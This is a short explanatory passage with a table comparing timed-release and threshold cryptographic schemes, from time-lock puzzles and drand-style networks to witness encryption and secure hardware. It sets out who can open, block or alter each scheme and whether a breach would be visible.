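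The table compares the schemes. Under any of them, someone who controls every copy of the ciphertext can also block the opening.

| Scheme | Who can open it early | Who can block it | Who can change the terms | Would a breach show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-lock puzzle | Anyone who kept the primes or the key, or has a much faster chip | Nobody, if the file is public | Nobody, once others have a copy | No |
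| Date network such as drand | A threshold of members | Enough members to leave the rest below the threshold | Members, but only for the whole network | Not if they sign in private |
| Vote by five of seven | Any five holders | Any three holders | Any five, by handing over their shares | Not if they combine shares in private |
| Date and vote joined | Five holders together with a threshold of the network | Three holders, or enough of the network | Five holders can change the voters but not the date | Not if both groups act in private |
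| Witness encryption tied to a committee's signature | Enough committee members | Enough members who refuse to sign | Nobody, once others have a copy | Not if they sign in private |
| Secure hardware | Anyone who extracts the key, or can approve a program that exports it | The chip's owner, the brokers or the manufacturer | Whoever controls the list of approved programs | Sometimes |

Secure hardware is the only scheme in the table that might reveal a breach, because brokers can log every request and an enclosure can show signs of tampering. But a request made with an extracted signing key would look ordinary in the brokers' log.
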